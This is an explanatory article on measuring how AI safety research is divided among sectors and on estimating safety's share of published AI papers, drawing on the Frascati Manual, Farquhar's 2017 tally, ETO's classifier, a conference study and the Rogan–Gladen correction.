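# Estimating how AI safety research effort splits across companies, universities, nonprofits and governments

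## What is being estimated, and why people want to know

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, by accident or through misuse. Companies that build AI models employ safety teams, university groups publish on the subject, and nonprofits run their own experiments. Since 2023, several governments have also opened institutes that test models and pay for outside work. For about a decade people have tried to estimate how the total effort divides among these organisations. Their answers differ a great deal, partly because they define safety differently, they count different things, and the companies disclose little.

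### Sectors, performers and funders

Government statisticians long ago faced the same sorting problem in measuring research and development (R&D) in general. Their usual guide is the *Frascati Manual 2015*, published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. Its chapter *Institutional sectors and classifications for R&D statistics* puts every domestic organisation into one of four sectors: business enterprise, higher education, government or private non-profit. For AI safety, these become companies, universities, government bodies and nonprofits. Universities have their own sector mainly because users of the statistics wanted one. Ordinary national accounts instead place each university among corporations, government units or nonprofits, depending on who controls it and how it prices its services.

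The manual also separates the performer, the organisation that does the research, from the funder, the organisation that pays for it. In AI safety the two are often in different sectors. In February 2026 OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million for The Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million for research on making AI systems act as people intend. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, created the fund. Renaissance Philanthropy helps to administer OpenAI's grant, and the other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and the Canadian and Australian safety institutes. OpenAI's money would count under companies in a tally by funder, and under the sectors where the recipients work in a tally by performer. Classifying it only by who runs the fund would wrongly assign it to the British government.

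### Why the split could matter

The usual worry about companies is that they favour safety work that also helps their products. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) describes three commercial reasons for safety research: a better reputation, compliance with regulation, and more useful models. The standard example of the third is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, and it also made chatbots more helpful. Delaney and colleagues left the values of staff and founders out of their analysis because they could not tell which lines of research a company would favour because of those values.

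Economic theory partly supports the worry. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a game-theoretic model and finds that a company supplying a language model may invest too little in safety because it does not collect the full benefit. It also finds that competing firms building products on that language model generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit.

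The publication record is mixed too. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on work done before a model's release, and only the universities still gave attention to ethics and bias. But high-stakes topics such as persuasion, misinformation and medical use made up a small share of both groups' papers, 4% for companies and 6% for universities. Profit can't be the whole explanation if universities neglect these topics almost as much. Strauss and colleagues also note that outside researchers cannot see the usage logs and incident reports that such work needs.

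University researchers have to publish, and people in the field disagree about whether this helps. In a forum debate, *The role of academia in AI Safety*, the opening post argued that writing papers forces people to offer concrete solutions to concrete problems. A critic replied that it pushes them towards quick subproblems and whatever work current systems allow, and away from the central difficulties. Both could be right about different topics. Delaney and colleagues suggest that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a model's internal computations mean, suits universities well because it yields papers and does not require the largest models.

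Funders also have priorities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, from December 2025, describes a nonprofit sector that relies heavily on donors with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement. Coefficient Giving, the largest donor it names, is also Transformer's main funder. Funders can influence research without anyone distorting results. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) reports that, across fields, researchers with industry support have produced work that better fits industry's interests, and notes that a company can get this effect by backing sincere researchers who already ask convenient questions. A foundation that picks grantees by their research interests will shape a field in the same way.

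Donors have a more practical reason to want the numbers. Delaney and colleagues warn that a funder who ignores what companies are likely to do may pay for duplicate work and miss the chance to support different approaches. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a 2026 forum post, argues that if commercial pressure largely sets how much safety work companies do, a grant for similar work mostly replaces money they would have spent anyway. This simplified model assumes someone can tell in advance what a company would have done. OpenAI says that companies are best placed to do research that needs advanced models and large amounts of computing power, and that outsiders should explore conceptual and theoretical ideas. Checking whether effort is divided this way requires measuring it.

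### Papers, people and money

Papers are the easiest thing to count, because they are public and list their authors' affiliations. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, for example, found 2,328 safety papers among those that three large machine-learning conferences accepted from 2019 through 2026. But a paper count misses research that companies don't publish. Delaney and colleagues write that a company may not publish a result because it could help competitors build more capable models, because it could help attackers get around a safeguard, or because nobody wants to write the paper. *On closed-door AI safety research* adds that a company expecting stricter laws may keep its methods private so that it can comply sooner than its rivals.

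Counting papers also gives a minor result the same weight as a year's work by a large team. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, which compared three companies' outputs, calls this the biggest fault in its analysis. Weighting by citations can change the ranking. In *The state of global AI safety research*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford are among the biggest producers of safety articles, but Google ranks first when only highly cited articles are counted.

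Counting people measures effort more directly and can include those who never publish. The usual unit is the full-time equivalent (FTE), so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* gives an estimate of about 100 full-time researchers on catastrophic AI risks when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and six times as many by 2025. The difficulty is deciding whom to count, especially inside companies, where outsiders often depend on conversations and hearsay. A headcount also ignores equipment, so a student with one graphics card counts the same as an engineer with a data centre.

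Measuring effort in money counts both salaries and computing, and amounts from different places can be added together. But grants are often public, while company budgets usually are not. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a 2026 dataset of the field's events and funding, found 657 papers on mechanistic interpretability in 2025, but about $1 million in itemised grants for interpretability over the whole period it covers. It concludes that research attention far exceeded funding. But some of the gap is probably an artefact, because companies such as Anthropic pay interpretability researchers from their own budgets, and a list of grants does not include those salaries.

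Different measures can divide the same project very differently. Suppose a foundation gives a university $200,000 to cover its costs on a project for a year. Two doctoral students work on the project full time, and a professor spends a fifth of the year on it. A researcher at an AI company spends a tenth of the year on it and lends some computing power. All four sign the resulting paper. Full counting gives one credit to each organisation with an author, while fractional counting divides a single credit among the authors.

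| Measure | University | Company | Nonprofit (the foundation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, full counting | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Papers, fractional counting | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| People, in FTE | 2.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Money, by performer | $200,000 | unknown | 0 |
| Money, by funder | 0 | unknown | $200,000 |

The company did half, a quarter or about 4% of the safety research here, depending on what is counted, and by one measure nobody outside the company can state its share. The foundation did none of the research but funded all of the university's part.

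### Farquhar's tally of 2017

The first systematic attempt at an estimate, *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (Farquhar, 2017), added up the budgets of organisations explicitly working to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, meaning the danger that AI far more capable than people could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Farquhar included self-described AI safety projects and others that people in the field pointed out. For organisations that also did other work, Farquhar estimated the relevant share from their lists of projects. The estimate excluded computer scientists who worked on verification, auditing or transparency for other reasons, because it is hard to judge how relevant such work is and to find out what it costs.

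Farquhar tried to count money in the year the work took place, which meant guessing how quickly universities spend their grants. For grants from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit funder, Farquhar assumed no spending in 2015, 37% of the total in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later.

| Spending, $ millions | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research at universities | 0 | 0 | 1.22 |
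| Technical research at companies | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 |
| Technical research at nonprofits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 |
| Ethics, outreach and rationality training | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| **Total** | **1.75** | **3.28** | **6.56** |

In 2014, nearly all AI safety research took place at the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California. Two years later, more than 50 organisations had some programme, and nonprofits' share of technical spending had fallen from 100% to 39%. Companies accounted for 34% and universities for 26%.

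These percentages cover only technical research. Farquhar did not divide strategy work by sector, although the largest strategy centre was part of a university. The table has no line for government, and it groups spending by who did the research. Most of the university money came from the Future of Life Institute, so grouping by funder would have moved most of that $1.22 million to the nonprofits.

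The estimate for companies is the weakest. Farquhar asked some researchers inside and outside the companies how much time individuals spent on safety, then multiplied by a rough $300,000 per researcher to cover salary, overheads and computing. At that rate, $1.60 million pays for a little over five researcher-years. Farquhar's own headcount for the end of 2016 was three to four FTE at Google DeepMind and perhaps 0.5 to 1.5 at OpenAI and Google Brain. Most of those at DeepMind had only just arrived, so five full years of work looks high, if anything.

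Farquhar also gave a warning that applies to any estimate in money. Several key researchers had moved from nonprofits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI, which raised measured spending a good deal but may have changed the amount of research much less. Farquhar wrote that a researcher who leaves a lightly funded nonprofit for OpenAI becomes roughly ten times as expensive. If someone who cost a nonprofit $30,000 moved to a company that paid $300,000 for the same work, the 2016 figure for companies would rise from $1.60 million to $1.90 million and the figure for nonprofits would fall to $1.81 million. Companies would overtake nonprofits as the largest performers of technical research, and total spending would rise by $270,000.

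The tenfold gap is not universal. MIRI had a budget of $1.75 million and seven research fellows at the end of 2016, or $250,000 per fellow, though the budget also paid for other things. Farquhar also allowed that a researcher might conceivably be ten times more valuable at DeepMind than elsewhere, in which case the extra spending would reflect a real difference in value. Still, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, the highest salaries in AI go to people at large organisations with a lot of computing power, so a split by money will tend to make companies look bigger than a split by headcount does.

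Anyone making such an estimate has to work in order, because each step depends on earlier ones. They first define safety research, then estimate its share of published AI research, then assign papers to sectors. Next they count the people, including university researchers who never call their work safety. Spending comes after the headcount because a company's budget is often estimated, as in Farquhar's tally, by multiplying its headcount by a guess. Grants are easier to add up than what companies and governments spend themselves. After estimating spending, it makes sense to ask which agendas, or lines of research with their own problem and methods, get little work.

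## Deciding what counts as safety research

Farquhar counted only work on the dangers of machine superintelligence, so a study of why self-driving cars misread stop signs would not qualify. Defining safety as making AI systems behave as intended would include that study, along with thousands of papers by people who may never have thought about superintelligence. Both definitions are reasonable, but they produce very different totals.

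### Four working definitions

Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) defines safety research broadly, as research on making AI systems do what they are meant to do, with as few harmful side effects as possible, under real-world conditions. Developers often don't state what a system is meant to do, so ETO assumes that nobody intends what a reasonable outsider would condemn. Illegal racial discrimination by a credit-scoring system therefore counts as a malfunction, and research on fixing it counts as safety research. The harm must also follow directly from the system's actions, so a paper on whether AI might eventually destabilise some kinds of government would not count.

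Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy used a narrower category, "safe AI development", which covers technical research on building systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. Headcounts of the field are often based on a different narrow definition, work meant to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, which can include policy as well as technical research.

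*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, the 2026 study of machine-learning conferences, sorted papers into four classes. The safety class covers frontier AI (the most capable models) and misalignment, where a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The other three are truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities.

| Definition | What counts | What does not |
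|---|---|---|
| ETO | Robustness, explainability, alignment with human intentions, bias, monitoring, testing for deployment | Most privacy work, research agendas, most policy research, arguments about what fairness means |
| Delaney and colleagues | Technical work on building AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale harm | Governance, fixes after release, using AI to strengthen society's defences |
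| Existential-risk definition | Technical, conceptual and policy work meant to reduce existential risk from advanced AI | Self-driving car safety, bias and other near-term problems |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Frontier AI and misalignment, in 17 subdomains from interpretability to policy | Truthfulness, general reliability, explainability, fairness |

Five imaginary papers show how these differ in practice. One makes an image classifier harder to fool with tiny changes to the pixels. Another trains a chatbot on people's preferences between its answers. A third reduces racial bias in credit scoring. The fourth, written with future AI in mind, proves a theorem about how a perfectly rational agent should act when others can predict its choices. The last proposes that governments license the developers of the most powerful models. The verdicts below are the author's reading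 of the published rules, assuming each paper comes from a company and period that Delaney and colleagues covered.

| Paper | ETO | Delaney and colleagues | Existential risk | 2026 conference study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image robustness | Yes | Probably | Only if aimed at advanced AI | Probably not |
| Chatbot preferences | Yes | Yes | Only if aimed at advanced AI | Probably |
| Credit-scoring bias | Yes | No | No | No |
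| Theorem on ideal agents | Probably not | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Licensing proposal | Probably not | No | Yes | Yes |

No paper gets a clear yes in every column. The broad definition also leaves out some work that the narrow ones include. The theorem and the licensing proposal both count as work on existential risk, but ETO would probably reject them. Removing topics such as bias from ETO's total is therefore not enough to produce a narrow total.

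Some of these verdicts are close. The theorem probably doesn't qualify under ETO's criteria, which treat abstract contributions as less likely to count. But Delaney and colleagues accepted a theoretical paper on what makes something an agent. They classified it as "safety by design", meaning research on building intrinsically safe systems, though a language model had labelled it mechanistic interpretability before they reviewed it.

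The image paper is also hard to place in the conference study. One of the study's safety subdomains is adversarial robustness, or resistance to deliberately misleading inputs, with 298 papers. But the study has only 105 safety papers of any kind from 2020 through 2022, when these conferences were already publishing a great deal on adversarial images, so most of that work must have been put in other classes.

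### Work that helps both safety and the product

Delaney and colleagues counted preference training as safety research, even though it also improves products. They placed it in a category called "enhancing human feedback", which made up 31 of the 80 papers they included. Excluding that category would raise mechanistic interpretability's share of the papers from 24% to 39%.

But removing them all would go too far, because the category also includes debate, in which two AI systems criticise each other's reasoning before a human judge. Debate is mostly not ready for use in products. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research, and they find the same overlap in tests for dangerous abilities. Evaluators often make a model better at a task, for instance by adding software that helps it browse the internet, to see how dangerous it could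 become. What they learn may help others build more capable systems.

*Safetywashing* (2024) recommends settling part of this question by measurement. If scores on a safety benchmark (a standard test) rise whenever models become more capable, a company can train a larger model and advertise the result as safety progress. The paper therefore recommends that makers of safety benchmarks report how closely scores track general capabilities, which it finds difficult to predict.

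That check is sensible for a benchmark, but someone sorting thousands of papers by title and abstract can't run it. It also measures progress, whereas an estimate of research effort has to include work that failed. It is more practical to give papers with both purposes their own label and publish totals with and without them.

### Judging papers by motive

The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* lists research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI that could change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Its compilers excluded a paper if its authors would probably have written it even without concerns about transformative AI. Otherwise, the database would have had to cover far too many papers that are relevant to the subject but not motivated by it, including most of those on adversarial examples. The compilers didn't require papers to mention transformative AI explicitly,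 because some researchers work in places where the subject would seem too weird.

The database's 2019 list included one paper on image robustness but left out another from the same year, with the same first author and four times as many citations. A robustness researcher objected in the comments that the main difference was that the included paper had co-authors at DeepMind. One of the compilers replied that the bias was towards safety organisations, which had sent in lists of their work, and agreed that judging motive could add to that bias.

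This is a serious problem for a split by sector. A nonprofit with a declared safety mission is likely to get credit for a borderline paper, while a doctoral student doing the same work in an ordinary computer science department may get none. That would understate the universities' share.

Oddly, the rule can also drop a successful agenda from the statistics once enough other people take it up. The researcher gave the example of verification, which tries to prove mathematically that a neural network will stay within set limits. If a small group at MIRI had worked on it and attracted little academic interest, its papers would probably have qualified. But two early papers by university researchers made verification popular, and the rule may now exclude those two papers because computer scientists seem to want such work anyway. The compiler replied that the imaginary MIRI papers shouldn't qualify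 either, which is consistent but doesn't stop agendas from dropping out of the statistics as they become popular.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) used a milder test, requiring a paper's stated motivation to include a clear need for safe AI. Other readers can check this, but authors can add a sentence about safety to a paper they would have written anyway.

### Evaluation, security and policy

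Whether an evaluation counts as safety research can depend on its purpose. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) separates ordinary benchmarks, which measure how well a model performs, from safety benchmarks, which assess its potential to cause harm. GPT-5 may do worse on a safety benchmark than the much older GPT-2 because GPT-5 is capable enough to produce harmful material such as weapon designs. The same chemistry questions could therefore count as capabilities research in one paper and safety research in another.

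Definitions also differ on whether research on deliberate attacks counts as safety research. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as avoiding unintended harm when nobody is attacking the system. The image-robustness paper would belong to security under that definition, but ETO lists adversarial inputs as a safety topic.

A policy paper such as the licensing proposal could count as safety in one dataset and ethics in another. The 2026 conference study has a safety subdomain for policy and governance, while *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) lists "AI governance" and "AI regulation" as ethics keywords. ETO's rules include governance measures that affect a system's side effects, but make public policy research less likely to qualify because it generally concerns the incentives of developers and other actors.

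### The case for each kind of definition

ETO chose a broad definition to capture many plausible views of the field. Semafor reports that some people in the field have criticized the widening of "AI safety" to include problems such as bias, while others have praised it.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue for a broader definition of the field than ETO's, covering all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on privacy and the concentration of power. One reason they give is that supposedly separate topics are continuous with one another. For example, a safety evaluation might test whether a model will produce hate speech or explain how to make a dangerous chemical. They also argue that people should compare efforts to reduce harm on their merits, without favouring those inside a traditional boundary. The boundary also affects whom politicians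 and the public treat as experts.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worry that equating safety with existential risk shuts out researchers with other concerns, and may turn people who doubt predictions of catastrophe against safety measures in general. To show how varied the field is, they searched two academic databases, added papers by following citations from 11 influential works, and narrowed 2,783 candidates to 383 papers, which they sorted into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled or corrupted data.

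Their review shows that a lot of research fits a broad definition of AI safety, but not that people generally use the term that broadly. They searched a database for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" will bring up papers about noisy data. The search also left out most preprints and the online forums where some safety researchers discuss their work. Both choices favour the conclusion that existential risk is a small part of the field.

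The main argument for a narrow definition is that it gives a more useful total. A donor worried about AI escaping human control learns little from a total full of papers on mislabelled images, and might mistakenly conclude from its size that plenty of people are already working on the problem. A narrow list can also be short enough for someone to read and check, which mattered for the transformative AI database because its compilers maintained it as a side project.

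Harding and Kirk-Giannini have the better argument about what the field should include, but someone estimating effort can accept it and still report research on catastrophic risks separately. The best approach is usually to collect a broad set of papers and label each in enough detail that readers can apply their own definition. The set has to include theory and policy papers, because a search built on ETO's rules would miss much of both.

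### How separate safety and ethics research are

Drawing a line between safety and ethics research would matter less for the split by sector if the same people did both. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes two fields that took shape from the mid-2010s, with ethics research developing around principles such as fairness and accountability and acquiring its own conferences. It reports that relations between the fields range from open confrontation to deliberate attempts to bridge them.

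Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how separate AI safety and AI ethics research are. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and had a language model discard irrelevant matches. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched both. They then looked at co-authorship among people with more than one paper. Their main result was that 83.1% of co-author links joined people from the same field.

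The 83.1% figure describes only specialists, whose work matched just one of the two keyword lists. Roytburg and Miller also report 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors, and these combine to give exactly 83.1% if the calculation leaves out every link to an author whose work matched both lists. Among specialists the separation is real, since random pairing would put only about half of the links within one field. But 2,328 of the 4,564 authors in the network (51%) matched both lists, so most researchers with two or more papers were not specialists by this measure. The keyword lists may exaggerate this mixing, because "testing" and "validation" are both on the safety list and could easily appear in a fairness paper.

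Other results in the study point to a modest gap. Chains of co-authors no more than five steps long connected 16.9% of pairs with one safety specialist and one ethics specialist, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. Only 15.0% of pairs of ethics specialists were connected this way, so part of the distance between the fields arises because ethics researchers are loosely connected to each other. Roytburg and Miller also emphasise how much the two fields depend on a few well-connected people. The top 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields, but the figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels.

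Including ethics would probably still change the split by sector, raising the universities' share, because Strauss and colleagues' comparison found that companies neglect ethics and bias. Many authors work on both safety and ethics, so a headcount also requires deciding how much of each person's time to count.

### Rules to write down before counting

An estimator should settle the rules before seeing any totals, since it is tempting to move a boundary when the result looks wrong. The written rules should cover at least these points:

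1. Which harms count, how large they must be, and how directly the research must address them.
2. Whether a paper qualifies by its content or its motive. If motive matters, the same test should apply to a university department and to an organisation with "safety" in its name.
3. How much of the paper must be about safety. ETO requires it to be the main subject, so a short impact assessment in an unrelated article is not enough.
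4. How to label work that also improves a product.
5. Where to put adversarial attacks, evaluations and policy research, with an example on each side of the line.
6. Which documents to include. Delaney and colleagues accepted whatever a company's website called a paper, which let in one of Anthropic's collections of short research updates. They found other papers by searching titles for keywords, and a commenter estimated that their initial list missed about half of Google DeepMind's work on mechanistic interpretability.
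7. What to do when a case remains unclear. ETO leaves the paper out.

Two people should then apply the rules separately to the same sample of papers. Where they disagree, the estimator can rewrite the rule and try it on a new sample. ETO's staff went through several rounds of labelling and revision before building a classifier, a program that sorts the remaining papers.

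## Measuring safety's share of published AI research

Researchers now publish more than a million AI papers every few years, too many to check by hand against a written definition of safety. Every estimate of safety's share therefore depends on a sorting shortcut that misclassifies some papers.

### Sorting whole clusters of papers

One early method saved time by sorting groups of papers rather than individual ones. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used a map of science from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which groups papers into clusters by their citations. They chose keywords for robustness, interpretability and reward learning (in which a system works out what people want instead of receiving a fixed goal). They found 42 clusters of mostly AI research in which at least 5% of the papers contained one of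 the keywords. They read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster and kept 13 clusters. They then read a random sample of titles and abstracts from those 13 and kept the eight in which at least 40% of papers looked relevant.

Those eight clusters held 15,197 papers, compared with over 1.9 million in all the clusters that were mostly about AI. That makes safety about 0.8% of AI research. Toner and Acharya's samples suggest that only around 12,500 of the papers were about safety, which would lower the figure to 0.7%.

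Clusters catch safety papers that never use the expected keywords, but they miss any safety paper whose citations place it among papers on something else, such as a reward-learning paper in a cluster on ordinary reinforcement learning. The total also leaves out a cluster of 1,268 papers on superintelligence and the future of AI, because most of them weren't technical research on a particular kind of safety. The measurement is hard to repeat because the map had a major update in August 2021, before the study came out, and the original eight clusters no longer exist in the same form.

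### The Observatory's classifier

The Emerging Technology Observatory, which belongs to the same Georgetown centre, judges papers one at a time. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for its database of over 280 million scholarly articles describes the process, which has five steps:

1. Find the AI papers. ETO trained a model on preprints that already had subject tags from their authors, then ran it on other articles from 2010 onwards with an English title or abstract.
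2. Label some examples. Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as safety or not. They chose articles that were likely to be relevant, including some from safety workshops, whereas a random sample would have contained very few safety papers.
3. Write labelling functions, which are simple rules that vote on whether a paper is about safety. One might vote yes whenever an abstract contains "adversarial example". Of the 83 rules, 69 used words, venues or dates, and 14 used groups of articles with similar wording. ETO kept only rules with at least 74% precision, meaning that at least 74% of a rule's votes matched the staff's labels.
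4. Train a classifier. ETO added 15,000 AI articles that nobody had labelled and let the rules vote on them. The combined votes served as rough labels, from which a fairly simple statistical model learned to recognise safety papers.
5. Run the classifier on every English-language AI article in the database.

The finished classifier found 79.8% of the safety papers among articles that staff had labelled, and 73.1% of the papers it flagged were about safety. Other researchers independently labelled 256 of the articles and agreed with the first label 75% of the time. If each person had marked 31% of the articles as safety at random, they would have agreed 57% of the time. Some of the classifier's apparent mistakes are therefore articles that two careful readers would label differently.

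ETO has published three sets of results, each covering six years.

| Release | Years covered | Safety papers | Share of AI papers | Safety papers with a US author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 2% | 40% |
| 2025 | 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | about 2% | 30% |
| 2026 | 2019–2024 | about 56,000 (calculated) | about 3% (calculated) | 21% |

The first two rows come from the Emerging Technology Observatory's (ETO) original post and its *Still a drop in the bucket*. The totals in the last row are calculated from country figures. ETO's current safety page lists 11,829 articles with American authors, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles. Its matching page for all AI research lists 459,932 articles for China, or 25% of the total, which implies about 1.84 million AI articles. Safety's share by these totals is 3%.

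The rise from 2% to 3% is smaller than it looks, because the 2% was rounded down. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI research*, about 400,000 computer vision articles made up 32% of AI research in 2017–2022. That implies a total of about 1.25 million AI articles, so the 30,000 on safety made up about 2.4%.

Safety's share of AI papers also varies widely between countries. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported that safety made up 5% of American AI papers and 1% of Chinese ones in the first release. The current figures work out at 4.5% and 1.5%. The Chinese figure is less reliable because the database omits many papers that appear only in Chinese journals.

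### Why the American share fell

Revised data probably explain part of the fall in the American share from 30% to 21% in a single release, so it may overstate any American retreat from safety research. The earlier release implies about 13,500 American articles (30% of 45,000), but the next has only 11,829, even though the two periods share five years. Replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised the count, because ETO's current page shows American output growing by 66% between 2019 and 2024.

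In October 2025, between the two releases, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) rebuilt its records of where authors work. According to *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, ETO had mostly relied on affiliations from its data suppliers, but now matches authors to organisations and countries with its own system. The change added more than 3.5 million country affiliations and corrected many errors, and ETO warned that some publication counts had fallen as a result. *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* confirms that the 2019–2024 figures build on these changes. Both announcements concern the whole database, so the link to the American safety figure is an inference, but it fits the numbers well.

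ETO also removed Web of Science, a commercial database, from its sources and lost about 7% of its publications. The loss is unlikely to have changed the American share much, because ETO found that it was fairly even across regions and fields. A 7% loss would also have reduced the count from 13,500 articles to only about 12,600.

Some of the fall is probably real. Between 2019 and 2024, safety output grew by 365% in China and 1,481% in India, far faster than in the United States. If the American count had stayed at 13,500, it would have made up 24% of the new total.

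The earlier drop from 40% to 30% is harder to explain. The worldwide total rose by 15,000 papers when 2023 replaced 2017, but the American count rose by only about 1,500, from 12,000 to 13,500. It's hard to believe that American researchers accounted for so little of that growth. ETO's second post doesn't explain the drop, though it cautions that some articles lack information about authors' countries.

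Comparing releases is therefore a poor way to measure a trend. It is safer to take every year from the same release and to treat the last two years with caution, because the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) says they may be materially incomplete. ETO's *Documentation* for its Emerging Technology Overlay describes a public dataset that marks each English-language paper in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, as AI or not, and each AI paper as safety or not. Anyone can use one monthly version of the dataset to calculate safety's share of AI papers for each year.

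### The conference study

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* covers a much smaller set, the 55,794 papers accepted by three leading machine-learning conferences. The papers come from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) from 2019 through 2026, and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) from 2019 through 2025. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorted the papers into the study's four classes based on their titles and abstracts, and classified 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as safety.

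| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Three quarters of the safety papers come from 2025 and 2026, so the overall 4.2% is a poor guide to the current share. The study does not include NeurIPS 2026, which takes place in December (NeurIPS, 2026). Adding it will increase the number of safety papers for 2026 but may not change the percentage much, because the three conferences have had similar shares of safety papers.

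Using a language model takes much less work than ETO's method, because nobody had to label thousands of papers or write 83 rules. The study also publishes the model's reasoning for each paper, so readers can check doubtful cases. But it gives no error rates. The researchers revised the model's instructions until the classification seemed fair by their own criteria, which is weaker evidence of accuracy than a comparison with independent human labels.

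The 25-fold rise may also partly reflect how papers are classified. A paper on tricking a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions fits easily in the safety class, but most early papers on tricking image classifiers seem to have been classified elsewhere, though they may have had much the same purpose. As researchers moved from image classifiers to language models, some work on familiar problems would have entered the safety class. ETO found that research on large language models grew by 886% between 2019 and 2024, so this effect could be large. Interest in safety has surely grown too, but the table doesn't show how much each contributed.

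The study covers only papers accepted at the main conferences, so it leaves out workshop papers, preprints, technical reports and blog posts, where a lot of safety research appears. The study recommends reading its results as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream machine learning, which is the best use of the 8.3% figure.

### How 2% and 8.3% can both be right

The most important difference is the years covered. ETO's 2% is an average over 2017–2022 or 2018–2023, while the conference study's 8.3% is for 2026 alone. Adding up the conference study's rows for 2019 through 2024, ETO's latest period, gives 585 safety papers out of 31,566, or 1.9%. ETO's figure for the same six years is about 3%. The conference study therefore has the lower share over matching years, and nearly all of its apparent lead comes from 2025 and 2026.

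The conference study's narrower definition would suggest a lower share. ETO also has about 96 safety papers from 2019–2024 for every one in the conference study.

The venues and denominators probably have the opposite effect. ETO divides by all English-language AI research, including many papers that apply AI to other subjects. Nearly 200,000 of its AI articles from 2019–2024 are about medicine. If none of those were safety papers, leaving them out would raise safety's share from 3.0% to 3.4%. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS concentrate on how machine learning works, so a safety paper probably has a better chance of appearing there than in a radiology journal.

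Toner and Acharya's figure of under 1% can also be right, because it covers older research and only the papers in eight clusters. ETO's 3% is the better estimate of how much of the whole AI literature deals with safety in a broad sense, though it stops at 2024. The 8.3% suits questions about frontier safety at leading conferences today. Neither figure measures effort, since both only count papers.

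### Correcting for mistakes in sorting

When safety papers are rare, a classifier that seldom makes a mistake can still give a badly wrong share. Two rates matter. The detection rate is the proportion of real safety papers that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate is the proportion of other papers that it flags by mistake. The observed share is made up of both kinds of flagged paper:

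observed share = detection rate × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it and explains that it fails when the two rates are equal, because the test then provides no information. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same correction to language models that grade answers, which is close to what the conference study does with papers.

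Suppose a classifier flags 2,000 of 100,000 AI papers as safety research, an observed share of 2%. If it detects 80% of safety papers and wrongly flags 1% of the others, the true share is (2% − 1%) / (80% − 1%), or about 1.3%. That is about 1,266 safety papers, of which the classifier finds 1,013. It also wrongly flags 987 of the other 98,734 papers, so almost half of the flagged papers are mistakes even though the classifier is right about 99% of non-safety papers.

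The table repeats the calculation for other values, always with 80% detection. The error rates are illustrative.

| Observed share | True share with no false positives | With a 0.5% false-positive rate | With 1% | With 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.5% | 1.9% | 1.3% | 0% |
| 3% | 3.8% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 1.3% |
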